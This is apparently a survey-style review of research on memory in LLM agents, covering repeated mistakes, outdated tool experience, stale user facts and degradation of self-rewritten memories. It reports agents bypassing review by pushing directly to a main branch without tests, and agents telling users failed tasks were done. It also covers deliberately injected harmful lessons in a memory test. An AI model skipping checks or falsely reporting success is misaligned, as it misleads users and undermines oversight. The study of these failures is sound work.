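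| Yi-34B with MemGPT | 50.0 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 25.0 | 32.2 → 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with Mem0 | 76.3 → 77.0 | 69.7 → 70.0 | 65.3 → 74.1 |

Qin and colleagues stored exactly the right information in Mem0 by hand. DeepSeek-R1 still barely improved on rules and conditioning, and nearly all of its gain came from priming. With the same help, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 35.7 to 76.0 on conditioning. They conclude that implicit memory is more than storage and retrieval. A simpler explanation is that the stronger model had already identified the lesson in the conversation, so a second copy added nothing, while the weaker model benefited from having the lesson singled out.

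### A developer's account of repeated failures

In ordinary work, the lesson comes from an earlier session, often from a mistake. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes building an app with live concert features with Claude's help. Claude can save notes to files and read them at the start of each session. It also reads a file of standing instructions, CLAUDE.md.

One part of the app was supposed to mark each concert as live at its start time. It failed every minute for 24 hours because it expected dates in a different format from the one the database software supplied. After an emergency fix, Claude wrote a companion feature with the same bug and, in the same change, removed the fix from the original. The next repair covered both features but left part of the emergency fix in one of them, which broke that feature again. Meiklejohn noticed only after no concert had gone live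 for two days.

A few days later, Claude fixed an unrelated bug that had stopped users from creating posts. It merged the change without waiting for the automatic tests, then pushed another change directly to the main branch, the shared version of the code, without review. The emergency fixes had gone out the same way. Meiklejohn concludes, "The notes accumulate. The behavior doesn't change." By his count, the memory system prevented no mistakes.

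His details support a more mixed conclusion. By his own account, Claude had saved no lesson about skipping the tests after the first incident, so it had no such lesson to ignore. The rule about checking how code behaves when it runs seems to have gone into CLAUDE.md after the incomplete repair. In his chronology, Claude pushed to the main branch and then saved a note against doing so, but he later writes that it saved the note first and then pushed in the same session. Only the later account clearly shows an agent failing to follow a note it had. An unsaved lesson needs a different remedy from one that the agent read and disregarded.

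The count of zero is also hard to verify, because when a note works there is no incident to record. Meiklejohn's instruction file had grown past 500 lines, and he observes that Claude kept making mistakes that the existing rules didn't cover. That is roughly what one would see if the old rules were working. His account shows that an agent with a memory system can repeat a serious mistake within days, but not how often this happens or whether it would have happened more without the notes. Finding out would require running the same task many times, with and without the memory.

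### Retrying a puzzle after a failure

Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison with a game called Bolt Unscrew, in which the player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole. When no free hole is left, the level can't be solved, but the game gives no warning and just stops accepting moves.

They took 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, restarted the level after each one, and let the agent try again for up to five minutes. In one condition they cleared its memory of the failed attempt. In another the agent kept the history, and in the third it had its own written summary of what had gone wrong. They then repeated the experiment on six failures with three models:

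| Memory of the failed attempt | Completed the level, main test | Completed the level, repeat | Reached the same dead end, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| History kept | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Agent's own summary | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

None of the 126 retries completed the level. In the main test, 79% of retries ended in the same dead end as the failed attempt before them. Memory affected behaviour a little. The agent's first move differed between the memory conditions for 20 of the 24 failures, but its later moves usually led back to the same dead end.

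The summaries suggest why, since all 24 attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, such as a click that had not registered. None mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and 15 recommended continuing with the old plan on the next attempt. An agent that followed such a summary would fail again. However, the histories often stopped before the final screen of the dead end, so the agent may not always have had enough evidence to find the cause.

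The zeros don't prove that memory can't help here. Agents with no memory also scored zero, and if a level is too hard to finish in five minutes, the completion rate will be zero whether a note is good or bad. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a correct lesson, such as "never fill the last hole unless the move frees a board". The tests used GPT-5.6 models, while the newer GPT-6 Astra completed 91.7% of the benchmark's objectives. Bolt Unscrew was also hard for Astra. In one session where it could also write and run code, it removed no boards in its first five attempts at a hard level and completed the level on the eighth.

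### Repairs that last

A success after a failure may be luck, and the only way to find out is to give the agent the task again. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* with a system called Self-Direction. When the agent fails a task, it reviews the run and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. The system uses these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be loaded or removed, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. When a similar task comes up, the system compares the task's description with those of earlier tasks and loads the adapter from the best match.

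Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had failed before, from three benchmarks, and gave it each task three more times. They calculated how many of the first-time repairs still held at later encounters:

$$\text{repairs preserved} = \frac{\text{tasks solved at every encounter up to } k}{\text{tasks solved at the first encounter}}$$

With Self-Direction, 76.9% of repairs held at the second encounter and 67.3% through the third. For the base agent, which retried but stored nothing, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

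| | Solved at the first encounter | Solved at the first two | Solved at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent with retries | 42 of 185 | 22 | 18 |
| Self-Direction | 52 of 185 | 40 | 35 |

The base agent's 22 is a necessary comparison, because about half of its repairs held without any memory. It solves some of these tasks occasionally by chance. Self-Direction did clearly better, but it still failed to solve 150 of the 185 tasks reliably. Most of its advantage came from GAIA, a set of research questions, where it solved 20 tasks at all three encounters and the base agent solved 7. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, it solved 7 and the base agent solved 6.

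Each encounter allowed up to two full runs, and a success on the second counted, so this doesn't test first attempts. In normal operation, the unchanged base model also makes the first attempt at every task, and the program loads an adapter only after a failure, which someone or something must detect. An agent could therefore make its old mistake every time and still have its repair count as preserved. This may only waste time on research questions, but the first attempt is what matters when the mistake is a faulty release or a deleted file.

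Kansal and colleagues also found that the lessons helped with tasks the agent had not practised. They trained 28 adapters on failed GAIA questions of the easiest level and used them on 86 harder ones. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second try without adapters reached 43%. Loading an adapter from an unrelated task made the agent perform worse than using no adapter. On GAIA, putting the reflections into adapters gave a success rate 10.3 points higher than putting them into the context as text. This comparison covers only the initial repair of a failed task, because the repeated-encounter test did not include an agent with written notes.

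### When a written note is enough

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) reports an experiment in which a written note eliminated repeated mistakes. A code project had two interchangeable login modules, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. One session recorded the decision, and in a later session an agent with an empty context had to choose which module to import. The agent chose the wrong module every time without the recorded decision and never with it. The result was the same for Claude Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

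With only five runs per condition, a rate of 0.00 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. The agents called the choice a tie and guessed, but they guessed wrong every time, so they evidently leaned towards one module and the team happened to have chosen the other. "Repeated mistake" also overstates what happened, since the first session had recorded a decision, not an error. Muku is careful about scoring, however. An earlier test of whether agents followed recorded decisions had shown 70% against 100%, but he withdrew the result after finding that the scoring program was marking correct replies as wrong. The later tests check the actual import line in the code.

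Muku describes the gap as one of information rather than reasoning. No model could have inferred the team's decision from the code, which is why the stronger model did no better than the weaker one. Once the decision was in the context, the agent only had to write one line, and it had no strong reason to write a different one. The request also led the agent directly to the decision, so the experiment hardly tests whether the agent would have remembered it when it came up unexpectedly.

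The puzzle agents' notes, by contrast, named the wrong cause, and even with a correct statement of the rules, the agents still had to plan several moves ahead. One kind of note did help. When Zhang and colleagues restored boards that had reached a dead end and told Sol, truthfully, that the board could no longer be completed, Sol got back to a playable board in 23 of 24 cases, compared with 8 of 24 without the message. Like the team's decision, the message supplied a missing fact that called for one simple action, in this case restarting. But it contained nothing about how to play, and 34 of the 45 runs that recovered with such a message went on to create another dead end.

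A note also needs to be specific. In another of Muku's experiments, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while a second agent was writing code that used the field. When the program warned the second agent that a teammate might be editing the file, the agent still used the old field in every run. When the program instead described the exact change and told the agent to code for the new field, the merged code worked in 15 of 15 runs with Opus 4.8 and in 3 of 5 with Haiku. The detailed message also arrived earlier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of timing. Vagueness may still partly explain why agents often get little from condensed lessons.

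When a mistake is serious and easy to define, builders can block it instead of relying on the agent to follow a note. Meiklejohn wanted the note about the main branch to prevent the push. A setting in the code repository that rejects direct pushes would prevent it regardless of what the agent had read.

### Reminders during the task

An agent can also lose track of something it learned an hour earlier in the same session. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this behavioural state decay, meaning that a requirement or a failed attempt is still in the record but no longer affects what the agent does. Their remedy is a second model that reads the last eight messages at each step of the agent's work and updates a store of facts and past attempts. It then either sends the agent a short reminder or sends nothing.

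In one test, the agent handled requests from airline customers. One customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records listed a regular member. Without help, the agent paid compensation based on this claim. With the second model, the agent received a reminder to rely on verified records. In such a case the user's request contains no cue, so the system as a whole can pass an uncued test even if the acting agent would fail it alone.

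On Terminal-Bench, reminders from Claude Opus 4.6 raised the number of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed from 32 to 39 of 85. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, the number rose from 37 to 39, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues then compared several kinds of help on 278 customer-service tasks, with Sonnet 4.5 as the agent:

| Help for the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 153 |
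| Entire memory store in the context at every step | 163 |
| Reminder only when the second model judges it useful | 170 |
| Reminder at every step | 171 |
| Advice from the second model, with no memory store | 169 |
| Ten entries retrieved by Mem0 | 169 |

Wu and colleagues present choosing when to stay silent as an important part of the method. In this comparison it made no visible difference to the total, although selective reminders did somewhat better when the three service areas were weighted equally. Showing the agent everything helped least, which fits the idea that a relevant fact is easier to use when it is presented alone. Advice without a memory store came within one task of the full system, which is the hardest result to reconcile with their account. Much of the benefit may have come from having a stronger model monitor the agent. The reminders could also do harm, mostly when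 the second model stated a guess too confidently or raised a needless concern that led to extra checks.

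## Tests in which the environment changes

A coding agent may run the rebuild script because the project still generates code from its definition file, or because running the script worked last time. While the project stays the same, both explanations predict the same actions, so even a perfect record of first attempts can't show which is correct. Suppose the team then moves to a different build tool and leaves the old script in place, where it runs without an error but does nothing. An agent that checks how the project builds its code will use the new tool, while one that repeats what worked will run the old script and may well report that the job is done.

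These tests keep an agent's memory fixed and change its environment, whereas the editing experiments changed the memory and kept the tasks the same. For example, *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) keeps the text of a procedure fixed, changes what a web task requires, and specifies in advance which responses count as signs that the agent is using an outdated procedure.

### Two designs from psychology

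In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described the Einstellung effect, in which people persist with a familiar method when a better one is available. His participants measured out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, they had to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is shorter. Many who had practised the long method kept using it, while people without the practice usually found the short one.

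The old method still gave the right answer there, so persisting with it only wasted effort. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, instead removed the reason for the action. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Then they made some rats averse to the lever's food and the others averse to the free food. In a final test, in which pressing produced no food, the rats averse to the lever's food pressed less than the others. Psychologists call this design outcome devaluation, and they say that an animal that presses as much as before is acting out of habit.

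Both groups had acquired a similarly strong aversion, so general discomfort can't explain the difference. The test also had to leave out the food, or the rats could have discovered during it that pressing the lever brought food they now disliked. Scoring only an agent's first attempt likewise prevents learning during the test from affecting the result.

Measuring only one action can still mislead. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water and then made them ill once. The rats performed the second action less often, but the first less often only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test.

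The designs of these experiments are useful to people who test agents. If an agent also persists with an old method, that doesn't show that the mechanism is the same as in a person or a rat.

### A calendar with a renamed field

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool changes after an agent has used it successfully. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. In one pair, the calendar's field for participants is "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In another pair, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. After a change, the service still accepts a request in the old form, sends the same reply as for a correct one, and ignores any field it doesn't recognise. Real software has similar inconsistencies. In Todoist, a to-do list service, priority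 1 is the highest in some interfaces and 4 is the highest in others.

The agent first completes one task itself, and the attempt counts only if the stored result matches the request. It then gets a similar task in the same conversation. The service either stays on the same version, so the agent's experience is still valid, or switches to the other version, so the experience is out of date. A third group of agents starts directly with the final task. The test runs each pair of versions in both directions with the same tasks, so agents with valid and out-of-date experience differ only in the version they practised on. It covered six models, with 12,624 runs across all conditions.

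In one run with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent scheduled an event and listed the participants under "attendees", as the service required. The service then renamed the field to "guests", and the new name appeared in the tool definition, which lists the fields a tool takes for the model. When the user next asked for a meeting with Grace and Erin, the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the call but stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and the event was correct.

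The results depended on where the agent could have learned of the change:

| Information about the current version | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Only the documentation lists the current field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The tool definition also lists it | 100% | 100% | 49% |
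| Only the documentation explains a number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

The first row is the only one in which valid experience helps much. An agent without experience has to guess, for example, whether January is month 0 or month 1, and it guesses right more often when the service follows the usual convention. An agent with valid experience knows the numbering because the user explained it in the earlier request. If the numbering has since changed, that explanation misleads the agent.

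The 23% success rate is weaker evidence about the agents' judgement than the other rows are, although it looks the most damaging. Reusing the rule was reasonable at first, because the user had said which priority was the highest and neither the tool definition nor the documentation contradicted this. Only the stored result could have revealed the mistake. All the agents reused the rule on their first attempt, so every success came from a later correction. Almost all of the successes came from two models, Qwen3.8-Flash (93%) and GLM-5.3-Flash (40%). The other four scored between 0% and 2%.

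In the third row, half of the experienced agents failed. These failures are harder to excuse because the correct field was in the tool definition and agents without experience always succeeded.

### Copying instead of checking

All the agents could search the documentation before acting. Agents without experience did so in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience searched in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the experience was still valid. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool definition and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

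The record of one successful call was enough for agents to repeat the old field, even without old documentation in the conversation. In two of the calendar conditions, agents had completed 135 of 144 earlier tasks without looking anything up, and their next call still repeated the old field in 61% of these runs. Xiong and colleagues had already found that agents reproduce the outputs of similar past tasks. The new finding is that agents do so even when a current description of the tool contradicts the old call.

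Whether an agent recovered depended almost entirely on whether it looked at the stored result afterwards. When the tool definition or the documentation could have revealed the change, the agent repeated the old usage without looking at the result in 184 runs, and 183 of them failed. In another 97 runs it repeated the old usage and then looked, and 94 of these succeeded. Qwen3.8-Flash looked every time and always recovered, while three other models never did. With complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

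Xu and colleagues have not established why the agents stop checking. Skipping the search saves work as long as nothing changes, and the agents could notice the change only by reading the definition closely.

### Practice and storage

With more practice, success with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten, while success with valid experience stayed between 97% and 100%. The agents also went from searching the documentation in 4% of runs to never searching it.

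All of this happened within one conversation. To test stored memories, Xu and colleagues had the earlier request introduce something the agent would need later, such as the names of "my review panel". Agents without the earlier task succeeded in at most 10% of these final tasks. The study defines the cost of outdated experience as

$$\text{cost} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{valid}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{out of date})$$

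and found a cost for every form of storage:

| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid | Out of date | Cost | First call repeated the old usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 0.53 | 83% |
| Memory file in the system prompt | 99% | 72% | 0.27 | 37% |
| Three retrieved entries from that file | 96% | 76% | 0.20 | 27% |
| Script the agent wrote, with a note | 91% | 61% | 0.30 | 71% |

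In at least 95% of runs, the first call contained the right people or other details from the earlier task. The memory worked as a record of facts, and the failures came from the procedure stored with them.

Notes may do less harm than a conversation because some leave out the old field and agents with notes searched the documentation more often. The scripts repeated the old usage about twice as often as the memory files. Scripts are useful because they perform the same steps every time, but this also means they keep using a field that no longer exists.

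### What a label changed

If an agent relies on out-of-date memory only because it has no reason to doubt it, labelling the memory with its version number might be enough to fix the problem. When Xu and colleagues added this label to the heading of the memory file, the gap in success rate between valid and out-of-date experience fell from 27 to 20 percentage points. Success with out-of-date experience rose from 72% to 77%, and the rest of the reduction came from slightly worse results with valid experience.

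The label did change the agents' behaviour, however. Agents with out-of-date notes searched the documentation in 44% of runs with the label and 24% without it. D is about 0.20 when measured by that action, although the success rate changed by only 5 points. Putting the current documentation next to the memory file reduced the loss from out-of-date notes further, to 0.10, because the documentation supplied the right answer, while the label only indicated that the old one might be wrong.

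The other remedies were tried with the earlier task still in the conversation:

| Addition | Documentation | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complete | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and update notice | Complete | 50% | 3.9 |
| System prompt: read the documentation first | Complete | 29% | 4.0 |
| User's message: read the documentation first | Complete | 99% | 3.7 |
| Check the stored result before reporting | Complete | 91% | 6.5 |
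| None | Incomplete | 23% | 4.8 |
| User's message: read the documentation first | Incomplete | 25% | 5.1 |
| Check the stored result before reporting | Incomplete | 69% | 10.6 |

The instruction in the system prompt did harm. Agents obeyed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. A likely reason is that the first search left the old documentation in the conversation and the agents relied on it. Putting the same instruction in the final message made every agent search again, but this solved the problem only when the documentation contained the answer.

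Checking the result helped in both settings, but agents still repeated the old call. With complete documentation, they did so in 84% of runs, then found and fixed the error. Fixing the error afterwards is good enough for a calendar entry, which can be edited, but not for an email that has already been sent.

Agents told to check also made more than twice as many calls per task as agents with valid experience, which needed 2.9 with complete documentation and 3.1 with incomplete documentation. The higher figures include repairs, though, and Xu and colleagues did not test this instruction with valid experience, so it is unknown how many calls checking adds when nothing has changed. An option that takes fewer calls is for the service to return the stored object after every change. Agents then succeeded in 79% of runs instead of 45% and needed an average of 4.6 calls. In 59 of the 77 runs that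 still failed, the returned object showed the error and the agent did nothing about it.

### Histories that researchers write

Many studies of agent memory give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with experience the agent had gained itself:

| Earlier task | Success after the change | Runs that checked the stored result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 46% | 30% |
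| Written by researchers, with a check at the end | 88% | 84% |
| Written by researchers, without the check | 58% | 17% |

A careful researcher tends to write a tidy example in which the agent checks its work, and the tested agent then copies the check along with the call. The drop in performance measured this way is 0.11, about a fifth of the 0.54 drop when agents had their own experience. Copying the check doesn't fully explain the difference, because agents also did better with the written history that had no check than with their own experience, even though they looked at the result less often.

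The study is limited by its small, synthetic services, each of which changes in one detail, whereas real updates often change several things at once and cause at least some errors. All six models ran in the same simple loop, and three are "Flash" versions, a name developers usually give to faster, cheaper models. Agents with built-in checking steps might do much better. Xu and colleagues did preregister most of their predictions for the tests with complete documentation, and all the directional ones held. They did not preregister the conditions that produced the 63%, 100% and 23% figures.

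### Changes that produce an error

Agents might adapt better if the old action visibly failed. Ye (2026) tested this in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, using a design based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent handles scheduling requests with three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group works at any time, and calls to the others return a failure message.

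Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Each run then splits into three copies. In one copy B keeps working, in another A works again, and in the third the agent has to switch to C, which has never worked before. Since the copies share a history up to the split, any difference between them must come from the change or from chance. The copies split again at turn 65. Four models each had 16 such runs.

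A turn counted as completed if the agent called a working tool, even if it also called others. Ye also computed an accuracy score

$$\Phi = \prod_k s_k$$

where s is the share of calls that went to the working group in the period after each change. The completion figures below come from the first split, and the accuracy figures are averages over all the branches:

| Model | Turns completed, B keeps working | Turns completed, switch to C | Φ | Φ with added instruction |
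|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

All four models completed fewer turns after the switch to C, so making failures visible did not solve the problem. Φ alone is misleading, though. GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest scores because it often called two or three groups per turn, even when nothing had changed. The extra calls are wasteful, but GPT-5.5's calls usually included the group that worked. An agent that called all three groups every time would complete every turn but score only 1/3 for each period.

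The added instruction was to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. It greatly helped the two more capable models but barely helped the other two. This only suggests a link to capability, because there were just four models, each with only eight runs using the instruction. The instruction would probably have made little difference in the renamed-field test, because the old call never appeared to fail.

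### Facts that expire

A personal assistant may face a change that nobody announces. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer this.

The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which language models drafted and experts edited. The two relevant conversations are mixed in with unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario comes with three requests. One is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. Another presupposes that it does, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The last is a request for something that depends on the two facts, such as a commute plan, but it mentions neither, which makes it an uncued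 test.

Half of the scenarios replace a fact directly, for example when a user from Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the others, as with the broken leg, a change in one part of the user's life makes a fact about another part obsolete. The table shows the best model tested and CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built:

| Request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | CUPMEM, direct | CUPMEM, indirect |
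|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Mentions neither fact | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2% and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. Gemini usually identified an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but mostly complied with requests that assumed the fact was still true. A tester who asked only the direct question would have greatly overestimated Gemini's performance.

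Failed retrieval explained only some of the errors. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, found the new evidence for 67.8% of the requests that mentioned neither fact, but still failed in 78.6% of those cases. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old entry that the evidence contradicted, but classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update.

CUPMEM has a model review related memories whenever new information comes in and mark each as current, outdated or uncertain. The program then treats outdated entries as history and blocks requests that rely on them. Like the "tried" tags in Anderson's geometry simulation, these labels have a rule that acts on them. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the average score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was smallest on requests that mentioned neither fact, so even enforced labels only partly changed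 unprompted behaviour.

However, some of the answers counted as failures may be reasonable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. To pass, the assistant must conclude that the user has moved, but a holiday would explain the scorpion just as well. The benchmark also scores written answers, which are weaker evidence about procedures than tool use is.

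### Detailed and abstract memories

The task can change while the tools stay the same. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had agents practise 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, adding to the same memory throughout. In ALFWorld, the first tasks were to put objects in places, and the later tasks also required cleaning the objects first. In BabyAI, the agent did a mixture of simple jobs and then had to find objects. One version of the memory held full logs, and the other held lessons that a model had drawn from them.

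The researchers calculated forward transfer, the success rate on the later kind of task after practising both kinds minus the rate after practising only the later kind:

| Environment and memory | Practised only the later kind | Practised both kinds | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, full logs | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld, lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, full logs | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
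| BabyAI, lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

An old log shows the agent taking an object and putting it down without cleaning it, so copying the log produces the wrong procedure for the new task, which requires cleaning. In ALFWorld, the earlier logs lowered success by 26.1 points on tasks that the agent could not solve without memory and raised it by 4.6 points on tasks it could already solve.

Hu and colleagues conclude that lessons are safer to reuse than full logs. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents, including one that followed commands from an old log that did not fit the new task. But in ALFWorld, the two kinds of memory scored almost the same after the change, at 71% and 72%. The loss with logs was large mainly because they had worked so much better before the change, which fits the strong results for full logs in Memp.

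A worse memory can get a higher transfer score. When the BabyAI agent stored each lesson separately instead of in bundles, forward transfer rose from 9 to 15 points, but final success fell from 55% to 47%. Transfer was higher because the agent with separate lessons started from a lower success rate, 32%.

The advantage of lessons in forward transfer also depended on task order, and largely disappeared when agents practised the harder kind of task first. Repeatedly rewriting lessons can also introduce errors, which this comparison doesn't capture. In an online-shopping simulation, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that workflows distilled from past runs became less useful as experience accumulated, while the raw logs remained useful.

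## How rewriting degrades memories and instructions

Many agents also edit their existing lessons or standing instructions based on new results. Builders use this to keep an agent's memory short and up to date, but a rewrite can also make it worse.

### The self-rewriting loop

The program collects the results of recent runs, often as logs marked only "passed" or "failed". A model then decides which actions led to each result and proposes an edit to the stored text. The program accepts the edit, in many systems without testing it, and runs the agent with the new text. Those runs supply the results for the next cycle.

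Suppose a coding agent's memory contains "After editing a record definition, run the rebuild script before the tests." In a new run, the agent rebuilds the project, clears a cache, and passes the tests. The "passed" label doesn't show which action mattered, so the model's diagnosis may wrongly attribute the pass to clearing the cache. The model may then propose "Before testing, rebuild the project and clear the cache", which drops the condition about record definitions. Once the program accepts this, the agent will rebuild and clear the cache even after correcting a spelling mistake. The tests will pass, as they would have without either step, and the next diagnosis may treat that as evidence for the rule.

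In symbols, each update computes

$$M_{k+1} = U_{\theta}(M_k,\ e_{k+1})$$

where M is the memory, e the newest run and U the model's rewriting. Earlier runs affect the new memory only through the old one. If the system has thrown away the logs, a detail that one rewrite drops is gone unless the agent rediscovers it. Even if each rewrite had an independent 98% chance of keeping a certain detail, the detail would survive 50 rewrites only 36% of the time, and 200 rewrites less than 2% of the time.

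The project page for *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* suggests that rewriting is most likely to drop specific facts, because they are the hardest part of a plausible lesson for a model to predict. In one example, GPT-5-mini repeatedly rewrote a lesson about puzzles in which the largest object changes colour. The first version mentioned size. After 50 rounds, the lesson was to find the objects with the highest value of some numeric attribute, without naming the attribute.

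### Collapse into a short summary

A memory can also lose nearly everything in one step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has the model rewrite the entire memory at every update. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday jobs by writing code that operates simulated apps. After 60 updates the memory was 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the memory to 122 tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without any memory.

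These percentages match 112, 96 and 107 of the 168 tasks in AppWorld's standard test set. The agent therefore solved only about five more tasks with the long memory, which could be chance, and 16 fewer after the collapse. Losing every note should only have returned the agent to 63.7%, so the remaining paragraph may have misled it. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

Rewriting can degrade a long memory because the model has to reproduce all of it to leave it unchanged, and a program that accepts any reply will accept a very short one.

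A similar collapse occurred in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, where the small model GPT-5-nano maintained a memory for ALFWorld. In one update it merged 50 entries, about 48,500 characters in total, into a single entry of 1,960 characters. Three models of different sizes then attempted 48 tasks with each version:

| Model | No memory | 50 entries | One merged entry |
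|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 36 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 37 | 24 |

The merged entry covered heating, cooling, cleaning and lamp tasks, but reduced each to a clause or a single step in one general routine. It was still better than no memory, but merging removed nearly half of the benefit of memory for the 9B model and almost three-quarters for the 27B model.

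Zhang and colleagues propose a system called ACE, which stores memory as a list of short entries. Each entry has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. After a run, one model call extracts lessons and another turns them into a few small edits. An ordinary program merges these edits into the list and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. Because no model ever writes out the whole memory, a bad reply can add a bad entry but can't erase the others.

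An agent without memory completed 63.7% of AppWorld's standard tasks. A version of ACE without these small, itemised edits completed 67.3%, and the full version completed 76.2%, so the edits accounted for 8.9 of the 12.5 points gained.

ACE's memory can still contain false entries. In a test of labelling terms in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% without memory to 76.7% when it received the correct answer after each attempt. Without those answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the call that extracts lessons with one that gave deliberately harmful advice. Accuracy was 76.1% when they did this at every fifth update, compared with 78.3% for an undisturbed memory, but it fell to 66.7% when they did it at every update, which is worse than having no memory. ACE can evidently still improve accuracy with a fair number of bad lessons in its memory, as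 long as most of the lessons are sound.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

A memory can get worse even if its length stays the same. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. One stored lesson was that changing a substance's state may require a lighter, an oven or some other source of fire.

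An invented example shows how such a lesson could arise. In one run, the agent boils water over a fire, and the model writes, "To boil water, use a fire source." In another, it melts chocolate, and the model writes, "To melt chocolate, use the oven." Both lessons are sound. In a later update, the model merges them. Because boiling and melting are both changes of state, it replaces the two verbs with "change the state" and lists the heat sources together.

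The next task is to freeze some juice. Freezing is also a change of state, so the merged lesson seems to apply, and the agent looks for a lighter instead of a freezer. The two original lessons would probably have done no harm, since neither mentioned freezing. The error in the merged lesson is hard to catch by proofreading, because heat "may" be necessary for some changes of state. The lesson omits the condition that the substance has to get hotter.

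To measure how much such merging hurts performance, the researchers gave an agent 15 ScienceWorld tasks in sequence. For each task, they compared a memory distilled from that task alone with one distilled from all the tasks so far. By the end, the score with the cumulative memory was 203 points lower. This is presumably the total difference over the 15 tasks, or about 13.5 points per task, because ScienceWorld gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100 and average scores couldn't differ by 203. Based on a language model's classification of the entries, over-general lessons accumulated about five times as fast in the cumulative memory as in the other, and useless ones about 20 times as fast.

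Bad merging may not account for all 203 points. The agent reads the whole memory, so the cumulative version also gives it lessons about other tasks, which could distract it even if they were accurate. In ALFWorld, the model distilled lessons for each task type separately and the program then joined the results. This memory worked better than one distilled from all types at once. Both versions covered every task type, so at least in that case, mixing the types during distillation did harm.

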